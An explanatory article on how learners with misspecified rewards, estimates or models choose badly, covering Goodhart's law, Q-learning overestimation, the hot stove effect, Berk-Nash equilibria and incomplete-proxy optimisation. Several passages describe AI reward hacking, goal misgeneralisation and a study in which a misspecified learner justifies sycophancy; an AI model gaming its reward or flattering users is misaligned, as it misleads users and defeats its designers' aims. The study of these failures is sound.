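# Misspecified payoffs in adaptive learners: how a wrongly valued action leads a learning system to act against its own fitness or purpose

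## Rewards, true payoffs and the three ways of misjudging an action

An adaptive learner is any system that changes its choice of actions in response to the results of earlier ones. Examples include a rat that returns to the door where it found food and a program that plays a game many thousands of times and gradually settles on the moves that scored well. Both repeat the actions they value highly, but the value they assign to an action can differ from what it contributes to the rat's survival and reproduction or to the program's purpose. When the difference is large enough, the learner harms itself or its owner, and it can keep doing so indefinitely even when its learning mechanism works correctly.

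Biologists, economists and computer scientists have all worked on this problem, mostly under different names. The most convenient shared vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with programs that learn by trial and error. A reward is a number the learner receives after an action. In a machine, code produces that number, while in an animal it can be thought of as the strength of the brain's signal that something good or bad has happened.

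### How a learner comes to value an action

The simplest learner keeps one number for each of its options. This number is the action value, the learner's current estimate of the total reward that follows from taking the action. After each try the learner compares the reward with the number it had and moves the number part of the way towards the reward:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

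The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. If an action has a value of 5, the reward is 10 and α is 0.1, the new value is 5.5. A high learning rate makes the estimate change sharply with each new result, while a low one averages over many results, so the estimate is steadier but slower to adjust when the world changes. At α = 0.1, a reward from twenty tries ago still has about an eighth of the weight of the newest one.

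A learner that always takes the option with the highest estimated value learns nothing about the others, so it needs to explore by sometimes trying options that look worse. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes two simple ways to do this. One is to choose at random a small fixed share of the time, say one time in ten. The other, Boltzmann exploration, makes the chance of trying an option depend on its estimated value. With two options valued at 4.9 and 5.1, the random method takes the higher-valued one 95% of the time, while the Boltzmann method (at a standard setting) takes it 55% of the time. With values of 1 and 9, the random method still tries the lower-valued option 5% of the time, but the Boltzmann method practically never does. Avoiding that option is efficient if its value of 1 is accurate, but if the value is wrong, the learner will hardly ever collect the evidence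 that would correct it.

Actions also have consequences that arrive late. The usual treatment is discounting: the learner multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it has to wait. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts at all. Adding this to the update gives the rule known as Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

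Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, r is the reward, s′ is the situation that the action leads to, and "max" takes the highest value among the actions a′ available there. The learner uses its current estimate of the next situation's value instead of waiting for later rewards, so a mistaken value in one situation spreads to the actions that lead to it. When an action has no later consequences, the extra term vanishes and the update reduces to the simple rule. Most of what follows needs only the simple rule.

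### What the action is really worth

The true payoff of an action is its value by the standard that ultimately matters. For an organism, that standard is reproductive fitness, roughly the number of its offspring that survive to breed. For a machine, it is the designer's aim. The proxy payoff is the quantity that the learning process increases as a stand-in for the true payoff.

An animal cannot learn from fitness directly because nothing in its body measures fitness. Fitness depends on the animal's whole life, and much of it becomes known only when the animal can no longer use the information. Even things that contribute to fitness, such as nutrition, are hard to sense. An animal can taste sugar, but it cannot directly measure how well most foods nourish it. So it learns from tastes, pains and pleasures, which evolved because they were correlated with fitness in the past.

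Designers of machines face a different difficulty that leads to the same result. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how developers train large AI systems, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note that human judgements are expensive, noisy and hard to observe, and that qualities such as truthfulness and safety are hard to define in code. Developers therefore train against a substitute, which may be a statistical model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, the verdict of a second AI system, or an automatic check such as a set of tests that software must pass. Each substitute leaves out some information. For example, a check on the final answer alone gives a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score if both end on the same line.

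Designers can also introduce a bad proxy when they know exactly what they want. A program rewarded only for winning a football match may play for a very long time before it has anything to learn from, so a designer might add a reward for touching the ball. Murphy warns that the program might then learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of winning. Designers can give such hints safely by assigning each situation s a score Φ(s) and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The program gains reward by entering a promising situation and loses it again on leaving, so the added amounts sum to a constant over a whole run, whatever the program does. The hints speed up learning without changing how strategies rank.

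A misspecified payoff is a proxy payoff that ranks some actions differently from the true payoff. Wang and colleagues similarly define a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true order of preference. A proxy that doubles every payoff gets the values wrong but does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. Discounting alone can do harm. An act that gains 10 now and loses 15 ten steps later has a true payoff of −5 if the later loss matters in full, but at γ = 0.9 it scores nearly +5.

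The best-known statement about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s, central banks tried to set policy using statistical relations between the money supply and the wider economy, but these relations seemed to break down worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. His law, as Goodhart (2006) gives it, is that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *goodharts law* (2018), apparently his own recollection, describes the line as a throwaway joke. Some evidence did support it. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites work across several developed economies in which the targeted measure of money behaved differently from the untargeted ones. The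 anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities.

### A usually beneficial act that turns harmful

A small example shows how a proxy can work well for years and then fail. An act gains 10 with probability p and otherwise loses 40. The learner's only alternative is a safe option worth 2. The act's true value is 10p − 40(1 − p), or 50p − 40, but the learner's reward counts only the successes, so the act scores 10p.

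| Chance of success | True value of the act | Value when only successes register | Safe alternative | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +5 | 9 | 2 | the act |
| 0.84 | +2 | 8.4 | 2 | equal |
| 0.70 | −5 | 7 | 2 | the alternative |
| 0.20 | −30 | 2 | 2 | the alternative |

While p stays at 0.9, the reward overvalues the act by 4, but this does no harm because the act really is the better choice. An observer who judged the reward by the learner's behaviour would find no fault with it. When p falls to 0.7, the learner's value for the act drops only from 9 to 7, still far above 2, so the learner keeps choosing it. Over a hundred tries it gains about 700 from successes and loses about 1,200 to failures, whereas the safe option would have brought 200. The learner doesn't become indifferent between the two options until p has fallen to 0.2, and by then it loses an average of 30 per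 try.

The reward in this example ranks the outcomes correctly. Success is best, the safe option second and failure worst in both the proxy payoffs (10, 2, 0) and the true payoffs (10, 2, −40). The only error is that the proxy understates how bad failure is. This reverses the ranking of the two actions, because one is a gamble whose value depends on the payoff for failure. Checking that a reward ranks good outcomes above bad ones is therefore not a sufficient test.

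Once p has fallen below 0.84, the learner shows a simple form of reward hacking, obtaining a high proxy payoff in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Murphy applies the term whenever a learner maximises a misspecified reward and the result is not what the user wanted. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, which turns the whole world into a paper-clip factory because its user forgot to rule that out. Wang and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases in which optimisation shifts behaviour towards outputs that score higher but are worse. The learner with the silent failures fits both descriptions, and the one-line update rule alone is enough to produce its behaviour.

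### Wrong reward, wrong estimate, wrong model

Faulty rewards are only one reason for a bad choice, and more experience does not correct them. At p = 0.7, more tries bring the learner's value closer to 7, the correct average of the rewards it receives. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) gives the standard guarantee for Q-learning: if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation indefinitely, its values converge to the optimal ones for the reward it receives. If that reward is misspecified, the same theorem implies that the learner will settle on the wrong values.

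In an estimation error, by contrast, the reward signal is right but the learned value is wrong because experience has been limited or lopsided. Take the same act at p = 0.9, with failures now registering at their full loss of 40, and a learner that has correctly valued the act at 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one failure lowers the value from 5 to 0.5. That is below 2, so a learner that never explores switches to the safe option for good and gives up an act worth more than twice as much. A learner that explores recovers quickly, because two successes bring the value back to about 2.3. In simulations of 2,000 random problems with ten options each, a learner with an accurate reward and no exploration found the best option in only about a third of them. In most of the rest, its early tries of the best option had gone badly and it never returned to that option.

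So experience corrects a wrong estimate as long as the learner keeps sampling the action it has misjudged. Even then, the guarantee requires endless experience, which no animal has. It also assumes that the learner stores a separate estimate for each combination of situation and action. Murphy notes that Q-learning may not converge at all when the learner uses an approximation instead, such as a neural network.

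Goal misgeneralisation is a related error, in which a trained system in new conditions pursues a goal that matched the right one only in training. For example, a program might learn to find the exit in mazes where a green lamp always hangs over it. Its reward may be flawless, but nothing in its training distinguishes going to the exit from going to the lamp, so in a maze with the lamp elsewhere it may head for the lamp. Wang and colleagues list the term alongside reward hacking as closely related. The difference is that training in the new mazes, with the same reward, could correct the fault. In practice, however, developers have often stopped training by the time the new conditions arise.

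Some learners hold beliefs about how actions produce results, as well as values for the actions, and use those beliefs to work out what each action is worth. A misspecified model is a set of such beliefs that excludes the truth, so no amount of data can lead the learner to it. Consider a person who takes the act at p = 0.7 and feels every loss in full, but is certain that losses are bad luck and would happen whatever the person did. On average, successes add 7 per act and losses subtract 12. The person correctly expects −5 from the act, but expects −10 from the safe option (its 2, less the same 12 of bad luck) when it is really worth 2. The act therefore looks like the better choice, and its results match the forecast, so the person sees no reason to reconsider.

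Exploration helps this person surprisingly little. If they take the safe option one time in ten, losses become rarer and they lower their estimate of bad luck from 12 to 10.8. But they lower it for both options, so the act now looks worth −3.8 and the alternative −8.8, and the act keeps its lead of 5. The person can see that losses come only after the act, but they don't learn from this because none of the beliefs available to them links losses to the act.

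These faults can look identical from outside. At p = 0.7, an observer may see the same bad choice from a learner whose reward omits failures, a learner whose slow-moving estimate still reflects an earlier p = 0.9, and a person who blames the losses on luck. More tries with full feedback will reveal the slow estimate by correcting it. With a learning rate of 0.01, it falls from 5 to below 2 after 36 tries on average. Persuading the person that the act causes the losses may end the habit quickly. Neither treatment helps the learner whose reward omits failures, which will keep choosing the act until somebody changes the reward.

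## Theory of estimation: how a learner comes to overvalue or undervalue an action

A learner's errors in valuing its options do not simply average out, even when the reward signal is right. A learner that chooses the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one it overvalues. If it gives up on options that disappoint, it also stops collecting the data that could correct estimates that are too low. A learner whose model excludes the truth can settle on beliefs that depend partly on its own actions.

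### Picking the highest estimate

Suppose a learner has noisy estimates of several options that are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. The estimate for an option chosen in advance will be correct on average, but the highest estimate will tend to be too high, because an upward error probably made it the highest.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the calculation that the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler used to introduce this "optimizer's curse" in 2006. When the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the higher of two estimates exceeds the true value by 0.56 on average. The excess is 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten.

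This happens even when the options differ in value. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the best option, and that estimate is correct on average. The best option is worth at least as much as the one the learner picks. So whenever the learner has some chance of picking a worse option, its estimate for the option it picks is, on average, higher than that option's true value.

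The excess shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the learner picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. Smith and Winkler (2007) gave these numbers in a correction to their paper after finding an error in their simulation. The original paper had reported overestimates of 0.22 and 0.05, which greatly understated the curse for unequal options.

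The excess is also smaller when the options share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If both estimates rest on the same mistaken assumption, they are too high or too low together, and the average excess is zero.

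This can be harmless when all the estimates are equally noisy, because the option with the highest estimate can still be the best bet, and the learner merely gets less than it expected. The choice itself suffers when some estimates are noisier than others. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy starts from a prior expectation of what such options are worth and shrinks each estimate towards it, shrinking the noisiest most. If options of this kind are worth 0 on average, with a variance of 1, an estimate of 3 with a noise variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5. An estimate of 4 with a noise variance of 4 shrinks to 0.8, so the option with the lower original estimate is the better bet.

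Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the prior. A hierarchical analysis partly answers this by inferring the prior from the options as a group. If the estimates for many options have a variance of 2 and noise accounts for 1, then real differences between the options account for the other 1. This works less well for a learner with only two or three options to compare. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces hierarchical analysis both in Smith and Winkler's paper and in another published a year later.

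### The same bias inside Q-learning

The optimizer's curse arises in Q-learning when the algorithm takes the highest estimated value in the next situation. The overestimate then spreads back to the values of earlier actions. Computer scientists call this maximisation bias.

Hado van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, demonstrated overvaluation with roulette. His program could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away, which paid $0. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents on average, so walking away is the best choice. After the program had updated every option 100,000 times, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67.

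The discount factor was 0.95, and every bet led back to the same table, so each update added 95% of the highest estimate to the bet's own result. If the highest estimate stayed $1 above the average, the average would climb to about $18, because 95% of $19, minus 5 cents, is $18. In the early rounds the gap can be far larger than $1, because a winning bet on a single number pays $36.

The inflation then fades extremely slowly. The learning rate in this run was 1/n at the nth update, which gives early and late experience equal weight. Once the noise has died down, the error under that rule shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−0.05, so halving it takes about a million times as many rounds. A learning rate that falls more slowly brought the estimated value of the bets down to about $9.60, but a value-maximising program would still keep betting. The theorem that Q-learning eventually reaches the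 right values holds in both cases, but convergence is too slow to help a gambler.

Van Hasselt's correction is to keep two sets of estimates, A and B, and train them on separate experiences. After each step the program picks one of them at random to update. If it picks A, it finds the action a* that A rates highest in the next situation, but takes the value of that action from B:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a) ]

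A lucky error in A can still determine which action is a*, but it doesn't make B more likely to overvalue that action. In roulette, the method brought the values close to the truth much sooner. However, it can also make the estimate too low. Suppose one option is worth 1, another is worth 0, and A identifies the better one three times in four. B's estimate for the chosen option then averages 0.75, below the better option's value of 1. Van Hasselt proved that the double estimate is never too high on average, and is too low whenever A might pick an inferior option.

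Overestimation can also arise without random rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) found that DQN, a program that estimates values with a neural network, made large overestimates in some Atari video games, although the games were deterministic. They credit Thrun and Schwartz with showing in 1993 that an approximation too inflexible to fit all the values at once can produce the same bias, because it sets some values too high and others too low, and taking the maximum favors the high ones. Their version of the correction, Double DQN, chooses an action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy. The copy has many of the same errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial cure.

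### Options that disappoint early

When a learner picks an option because it overestimates it, the results can correct the mistake, but when it avoids an option because it underestimates it, it gets no results to learn from. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either.

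A learner chooses between a gamble that pays 12 or 0 with equal chance, worth 6 on average, and a safe option that always pays 5. It starts with the correct value for each. It uses the simple update rule with a learning rate of 0.5, so each result moves the chosen option's value halfway towards that result, and it always takes the option it currently values more. Sixteen such learners, one for each possible run of luck over four tries, fare as follows.

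| Try | Result | Learners | New value of the gamble | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 3 | safe option |
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 9 | gamble |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4.5 | safe option |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 10.5 | gamble |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 5.25 | gamble |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 11.25 | gamble |
| 4 | 0, after a 0 | 1 | 2.6 | safe option |
| 4 | 12, after a 0 | 1 | 8.6 | gamble |
| 4 | 0, after a 12 | 1 | 5.6 | gamble |
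| 4 | 12, after a 12 | 1 | 11.6 | gamble |

Thirteen of the sixteen learners have left the better option, and the remaining three will eventually leave too, because two zeros in a row bring any value below 5. The learner with a value of 11.6 greatly overvalues the option, but it keeps playing, and its next few results will pull the value down. The eight that dropped out at 3 receive no further results, so their value stays at 3. The average value across all sixteen is 4.4. It would have been exactly 6 if every learner had taken all four tries.

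A gamble that pays 7 or 5 is also worth 6, but its estimated value can never drop as low as 5, and all sixteen learners stay with it indefinitely. A wider spread of results makes an early disappointment more likely to be big enough to end a learner's sampling. An observer who saw the same learners abandon the 12-or-0 gamble and keep the 7-or-5 one would naturally conclude that they dislike risk, even though they count every unit of reward equally.

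Denrell and March offered this as an alternative explanation of the caution and resistance to change that people usually attribute to character or culture. Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, report that Denrell later proved that a learner with no aversion to risk can behave as if it were risk-averse if it sees results only for the option it chooses. A learner that also saw the result of the gamble it rejected would not develop this apparent risk aversion.

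A learner can also come to undervalue an option without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that takes fewer samples of what it thinks is worse, as an animal might when it looks for one kind of plant and comes across another by accident. The learner takes two samples of an option whose results average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If those two average above 0, it takes ten more, and otherwise it takes one more. Its final average is −0.141 in expectation, and 58.7% of such learners end with an average below zero.

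The bias arises because later results dilute a good first average more than a bad one. On average, ten more results bring a first average of +1 down to +1/6, whereas one more result brings a first average of −1 up only to −2/3. The bias grows in proportion to how variable the payoffs are. A learner that samples more after bad results, like a factory that retests only the parts that fail, becomes too optimistic instead.

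Denrell shows that Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of each sample, only partly escape the hot stove effect. Their beliefs are unbiased when averaged over all learners and all the options they might face. But with normally distributed payoffs and a normal prior, most learners still end with beliefs below the prior average, offset by a minority with much higher beliefs. Pessimism can therefore be widespread even among learners who handle their evidence perfectly. Denrell also cites experimental support for the hot stove effect in people.

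### Learning with a model that excludes the truth

More data can only lead a learner with a misspecified model, like the person who blamed every loss on bad luck, to whichever of its wrong models fits the data best. Which model fits best also depends on the learner's actions, because they generate the data.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, worked out where this process can come to rest. They measure how badly a candidate model fits by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of a result and the probability that the model assigned to it. For a learner without private information, the measure is

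K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) · E[ ln ( Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x) ) ]

Here σ(x) is how often the learner takes action x, Q(y | x) is the true probability of result y after that action, and Q_θ(y | x) is the probability under model θ. The average E is taken over results using their true probabilities Q. The formula weights a model's prediction errors for each action by how often the learner takes that action, so errors about actions it never takes don't count.

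A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which the learner's actions are the best ones given its belief, and that belief puts all its weight on the admissible models that minimise K for the same pattern of actions. If the beliefs were correct instead of best-fitting, this would be an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium exists whenever there are finitely many actions and results, and that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners settles, it settles on one of these equilibria.

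Their example is a monopolist with no costs who can charge 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist assumes that sales equal a − b × price, plus random noise. This line would fit average sales at both prices exactly if a were 42 and b were 4, but the monopolist considers only a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5.

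If the monopolist always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. This correctly predicts sales of 34 at the low price, but it also predicts sales of 10 at the high price, and therefore revenue of 100, so the monopolist switches to the high price. If it always charges 10, several lines fit its sales perfectly, such as a = 37 and b = 3.5. That line predicts revenue of 60 at the low price and 20 at the high one. All the other perfect fits also predict more revenue at the low price, so the monopolist switches back.

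The only steady state is a mixture of the two prices. The monopolist sees them as equally good when a = 12b, which holds here at a = 40 and b = 10/3. That line fits the data when the monopolist charges 2 in 35 of every 36 periods and 10 in the other. It then expects about 66.7 from either price, but the low price actually yields 68 and the high price 20.

Its average revenue in this equilibrium is also 66.7. The two figures match because the best-fitting slope makes the errors at the two prices cancel once each is multiplied by its price and frequency. A monopolist that compared only its total revenue with its forecast would therefore find nothing wrong. If it checked the rare high-price periods separately, it would see sales of about 2 instead of the expected 6.7 and might begin to doubt its assumptions, but Bayes' rule alone gives it no way to reject the whole set of models.

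The monopolist keeps trying both prices and stays wrong about both, so its error does not come from failing to try an option. In what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, by contrast, people have correct beliefs about the actions they take and are wrong only about those they avoid.

Other wrong models do more harm, and some do none. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who faces a progressive income tax and mistakes the average tax rate for the rate on the next pound earned. The average rate is lower, so the worker works too much. A second worker wrongly believes that every extra pound is taxed at the same rate, but learns the right rate for the income they actually earn, and so works the right amount.

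In their example of an instructor, a student's performances vary by pure luck, so a better one usually follows a bad one. The instructor criticises bad performances, sees the next ones improve, and credits the criticism.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the same theory to AI systems. In its model, a learner with wrong beliefs may find it justifiable to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy), even where honesty is the better policy. This is a mathematical result about an idealised learner, and it does not establish whether real systems behave this way for this reason.

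### Why the best fit can lead to the wrong act

The monopolist loses only a little, but *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models* (Massari and Newton, 2020) gives a simpler case with a larger loss. A coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a player earns a dollar for each correct guess. She considers only two models, one in which the chance of heads is 45% and one in which it is 90%. The divergence from the truth is about 0.13 for the first model and 0.15 for the second, so Bayes' rule leads her to the first. She guesses tails every time and is right 30% of the time. If she had believed the worse-fitting model, she would have guessed heads and been right 70% of the time.

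After a hundred tosses with 70 heads, a player who began with equal confidence in both models favours the 45% model by about 14 to 1. The 90% model loses because it gave tails a probability of only 10%, so each of the 30 tails counts heavily against it. The player's guess, however, depends only on whether the believed probability of heads is above or below 50%. Bayes' rule favours models with accurate probabilities even where accuracy has no effect on the choice, and it ignores the consequences of mistakes. This does no harm in the long run when the true model is among the candidates, since that model both fits best and leads to the best action. Otherwise, the model that fits best can lead to a worse action than another candidate would.

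Massari and Newton therefore propose a learning rule that scores models by payoff. The rule pairs each model with the action it recommends and, after each round, multiplies the pair's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with what that action would have earned. Over the same hundred tosses, the action recommended by the 90% model earns 70 dollars and the one recommended by the 45% model earns 30, so the odds in favour of the 90% model reach e^40 to 1. Massari and Newton call the point where learning settles a misspecified Nash equilibrium, in which each player holds whichever admissible belief leads to the highest actual payoff, given what the others do. In this equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 in every period and earns 68.

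The rule still cannot find an action that none of the admissible models recommends. It also requires information about what each recommended action would have earned. A coin toss provides this for every possible bet, but a sale at one price does not show what another price would have earned. And a belief chosen for one purpose can lead to bad decisions when used for another. A player who believes that heads has a 90% chance would risk 4 dollars to win 1 on heads, expecting to gain 50 cents. If the true chance is 70%, the bet loses 50 cents on average.

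Massari and Newton argue that followers of such a rule could displace Bayesians in an evolving population. However, *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) shows that a learner may adopt a better-fitting model and do worse. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) finds that when players compete, the outcome can also depend on how common each model is.

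### What exploration can correct, and what it costs

Exploration is the natural answer to the hot stove effect, but it works well only if the learner also averages over enough results. If the learner with the 12-or-0 gamble chooses at random in one round out of ten, it retries the gamble about once in twenty rounds after leaving it. A single win brings the learner back, but that win takes 40 rounds to arrive on average, and a short losing run soon drives the learner away again. In the long run, it takes the better option in little more than a tenth of its rounds. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.5, its estimate of the gamble's value would typically differ from the true average of 6 by only about 0.4 and would seldom fall below 5. However, that learner would also be slow to notice if the gamble got worse.

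Homma and Takezawa simulated evolving learners and found that agents who chose more randomly did better in some tasks where the riskier option yielded more, because they avoided getting stuck with the poorer option.

How much a learner loses by exploring depends on how bad the rejected option really is. A wasted round on the gamble above lowers the expected payoff by 1. A round on the earlier act, which has a 20% chance of success and loses 40 when it fails, lowers it by 32, because the act is worth −30 and the safe option 2. Retrying that act in one round out of twenty would cut the average payoff per round from 2 to 0.4. An animal that could die from a failed try has even more reason not to test a pessimistic estimate.

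More experience also reduces maximisation bias, but at a diminishing rate. The noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of tries, so halving the overestimate takes four times as many tries, and many of the extra ones go to poor options. In roulette, more experience did not fix the bias within any reasonable time, even though the program updated every bet in every round and had nothing left to explore. Separating the choice of an action from the estimate of its value did help.

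When a learner's model is misspecified, exploration sometimes leads it to the right choice even though its beliefs remain wrong. Suppose that the monopolist charges the high price, 10, in one period out of twenty regardless of its beliefs. Its best-fitting line then predicts revenue of 66 from the low price and 55 from the high one. This ranks the prices correctly but overestimates revenue from the high price, which is actually 20. The trials cost an average of 2.4 per period, more than the 1.3 cost of the equilibrium error they prevent.

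Experimenting would help the instructor more than the player who guesses coin tosses. If the instructor tossed a coin to choose between praise and criticism, the average change would turn out to be the same after each, though some of the praise and criticism would be undeserved. The player has nothing to try, because every toss already shows what both guesses would have earned, and a thousand more tosses would only make her surer of tails.

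## Theory of proxies that leave something out

The earlier learner whose reward left out failures could lose no more than it lost in one bad gamble. The damage can be much greater when a learner can move resources from what its reward omits to what its reward includes.

### Features, limits and an incomplete proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, gave this problem its standard mathematical form. They describe the state of the world by n features, which are numbers that each measure something a person wants more of. The true payoff rises with every feature, while the proxy payoff rises with only some of them and does not depend on the rest.

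The features all draw on a shared resource, and raising any one of them uses more of it. A state is feasible only if its total use of the resource stays within a limit and no feature falls below its own minimum. An optimiser moves through feasible states until the proxy payoff is as high as possible. The optimiser can use any method and take any route.

One example is a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true payoff is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality is harder but possible, so the designers include only those two in the proxy.

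Suppose that no feature can fall below zero, and that the system starts with revenue and quality at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each. The true payoff, the sum of all four, is 18. If the system raises the first pair and lowers the second, keeping the features within each pair equal, it passes through the best possible state, where each feature is 5 and the true payoff is 20. It continues past that state because the proxy counts only revenue and quality, and their total of 10 can still rise. It ends with revenue and quality at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero, and the true payoff falls to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the true payoff eventually dropped below its starting level whichever two features the designers chose for the proxy.

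### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

A short proof shows why the omitted features end at zero, their minimum. Suppose the optimiser has finished but diversity is still above its minimum. Lowering diversity slightly leaves the proxy payoff unchanged, because the proxy omits diversity, but frees some of the resource that all features share. The optimiser can use the freed resource to increase revenue slightly, which raises the proxy payoff. The proxy payoff was therefore not at its maximum, which contradicts the assumption that the optimiser had finished. The same argument applies to any omitted feature above its minimum.

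Because the proof does not use the true payoff, it also covers a proxy that has no value in itself and is only correlated with something valuable, as a step count is with health. If steps and health compete for the same resource, fully optimising steps drives health to its minimum, however strongly the two were correlated beforehand.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about the shared resource. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee objected that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work". A factory manager, for example, might maximise output and ignore the condition of the machines. If neglected machines break down, cutting maintenance beyond a certain point frees no resources for output, so the manager will keep some maintenance going even though the proxy omits it. The proof also requires an optimiser that can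 change every feature, because an optimiser cannot trade away something it has no control over, such as the well-being of a community.

### A worked example with two features

An omitted feature at its minimum is not always a disaster, and Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks when it is one. His example has two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. The true payoff is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

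2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each additional unit of a feature takes twice as much of the resource as the one before it. The best feasible state splits the resource equally between the two features, so 2^x = 2^y = 10. That makes x and y about 3.32 each and the true payoff about 6.64.

Beauty (y) is hard to measure, so the proxy counts only happiness (x). The proxy is highest when y is 0. Beauty then uses 2^0 = 1 unit of the resource, which leaves 19 for happiness, so x = log₂ 19, or about 4.25. The true payoff at that point is also about 4.25.

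If the world starts at (3, 3), full optimisation lowers the true payoff from 6 to 4.25. The table shows an optimiser that uses up the spare resource before it takes from y.

| State (x, y) | Resource used | Proxy payoff | True payoff | Loss of y per unit of x gained, at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 16 | 3 | 6 | none, because some resource is spare |
| (3.58, 3) | 20 | 3.58 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
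| (4, 2) | 20 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| (4.17, 1) | 20 | 4.17 | 5.17 | 9 |
| (4.25, 0) | 20 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 19 |

The first steps bring only gains. By (4, 2) the optimiser has lost everything it gained, and the last quarter-unit increase in happiness reduces beauty by two units. The trade-off gets steadily worse, but the proxy payoff keeps rising, so the proxy gives the optimiser no reason to stop.

Starting from (2, 2), the same process raises the true payoff from 4 to a peak of 6 at (4, 2), then lowers it to 4.25. Someone who compared only the start and the end would see a small improvement and miss the larger loss after the peak.

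### When full optimisation does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a general condition for harm. For every payoff level v, the states that are within the resource limit and have a true payoff of at least v must form a compact set, meaning it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. This set ignores the features' minimum values. Roughly, any change to the world, taken far enough, either exceeds the resource limit or becomes undesirable. They proved that this condition holds exactly when full optimisation of any incomplete proxy can push the true payoff below any chosen level, provided that an omitted feature has a low enough minimum.

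Neth's example meets the condition. If beauty could fall to −10 instead of stopping at 0, the optimiser would raise happiness to only 4.32, and the true payoff would be about −5.7. With a minimum of −100, the true payoff would be about −96.

The condition fails in a second example, where x + y may be at most 5, the true payoff is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Giving up one unit of x always allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the trade always raises the true payoff. With minimum values of zero, the optimiser ends at (0, 5). The omitted feature, x, has fallen to its minimum, as the theorem predicts, but the true payoff is 10, the highest possible.

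Neth uses "proxy failure" to mean a fall in the true payoff caused by maximising a proxy. One of his two objections to compactness as an explanation of proxy failure is that the condition is too weak. In his example, compactness holds whether the world starts at (3, 3) or (2, 2), but full optimisation makes things worse only from (3, 3). From (2, 2), the loss of beauty is smaller than the gain in happiness because beauty can't fall below zero.

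The other objection is that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every true payoff that has a floor. The payoff 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) ranks all states in the same order as x + y but always lies between 0 and 1. With this payoff, the best state is still (3.32, 3.32) and the proxy still leads to (4.25, 0). But every state now has a payoff above 0, even one with beauty at minus a million, so for v = 0 the set is unbounded and therefore not compact. The example shows that ordinary harm needs a different explanation. It doesn't refute the original theorem, which concerns unlimited losses, because a payoff with a floor cannot have those.

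Neth proposes two conditions in its place:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true payoff, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum in the starting state, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the starting state.

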